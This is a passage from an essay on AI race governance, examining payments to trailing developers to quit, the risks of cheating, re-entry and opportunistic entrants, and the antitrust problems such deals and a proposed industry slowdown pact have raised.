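Stafford and Trager think large-scale cheating would be noticed, because a serious research programme has to hire people and acquire resources. A little undetected research might even help by making laggards more willing to sign an agreement. This is less reassuring if a small team could cause the disaster, as a few people in one laboratory might with dangerous pathogens.

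A company that quits the race may later return, which is a separate problem from cheating. It still has its knowledge and probably copies of its models, and if it has only rented out its chips, it can ask for them back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. To discourage a return, a third party could hold the payment and release it in instalments, and the company would forfeit the rest if it started again. The remaining instalments must always be worth more to the company than returning to the race. The amount needed should fall over time as the company's technology goes out of date.

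### Paying for exits can attract entrants

If laggards can earn money by leaving, people may start companies to be paid to close them. If every quitter receives 0.049 and building a developer that rivals take seriously costs 0.02, each new developer makes a profit of 0.029 by entering and leaving. Under every-contestant risk, it also adds to the danger until it leaves. The payers could announce that they will pay only developers that existed before a certain date. But they would still gain from paying a dangerous newcomer that appeared after that date, so newcomers may not believe them.

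Paying laggards to leave can also reward carelessness. In the example with A and B, the exit of a laggard with a hazard of 0.01 would be worth 0.083 to the two of them together. With a hazard of 0.10, its exit would be worth 0.171. The more dangerous laggard should be cheaper to remove because it has less to gain by staying. It would accept 0.049, while the safer one would want 0.071. But a laggard that bargains well can ask for a share of its rivals' gain, which it can increase by taking fewer precautions. Setting a flat price in advance would remove this incentive, though it would overpay some laggards and be too low to tempt others.

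### Competition law

Paying a rival to stop competing is close to what competition law exists to prevent. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against two companies that sold bar exam courses, one of which had withdrawn from Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there. AI companies would argue that their purpose was safety, but a leader that buys out a rival gets both safety and market power, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one it was paying for.

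Even talk of a joint slowdown has led to a lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, in breach of the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. They allege that the agreement harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

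AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do, because existing law already leaves several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the same question to a panel of contributors in November.

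That debate concerns slowing down together, and a paid exit would be harder to defend because it removes a competitor permanently. A company that decides on its own to quit needs no agreement and runs little legal risk. OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing that way, but probably not its promise to assist the project that is about to win, which involves negotiating agreements with that project. If a government paid the trailing developer, it would avoid a private deal between competitors and keep rivals from leaving the bill to one another, but it would still have to decide which developer to pay.
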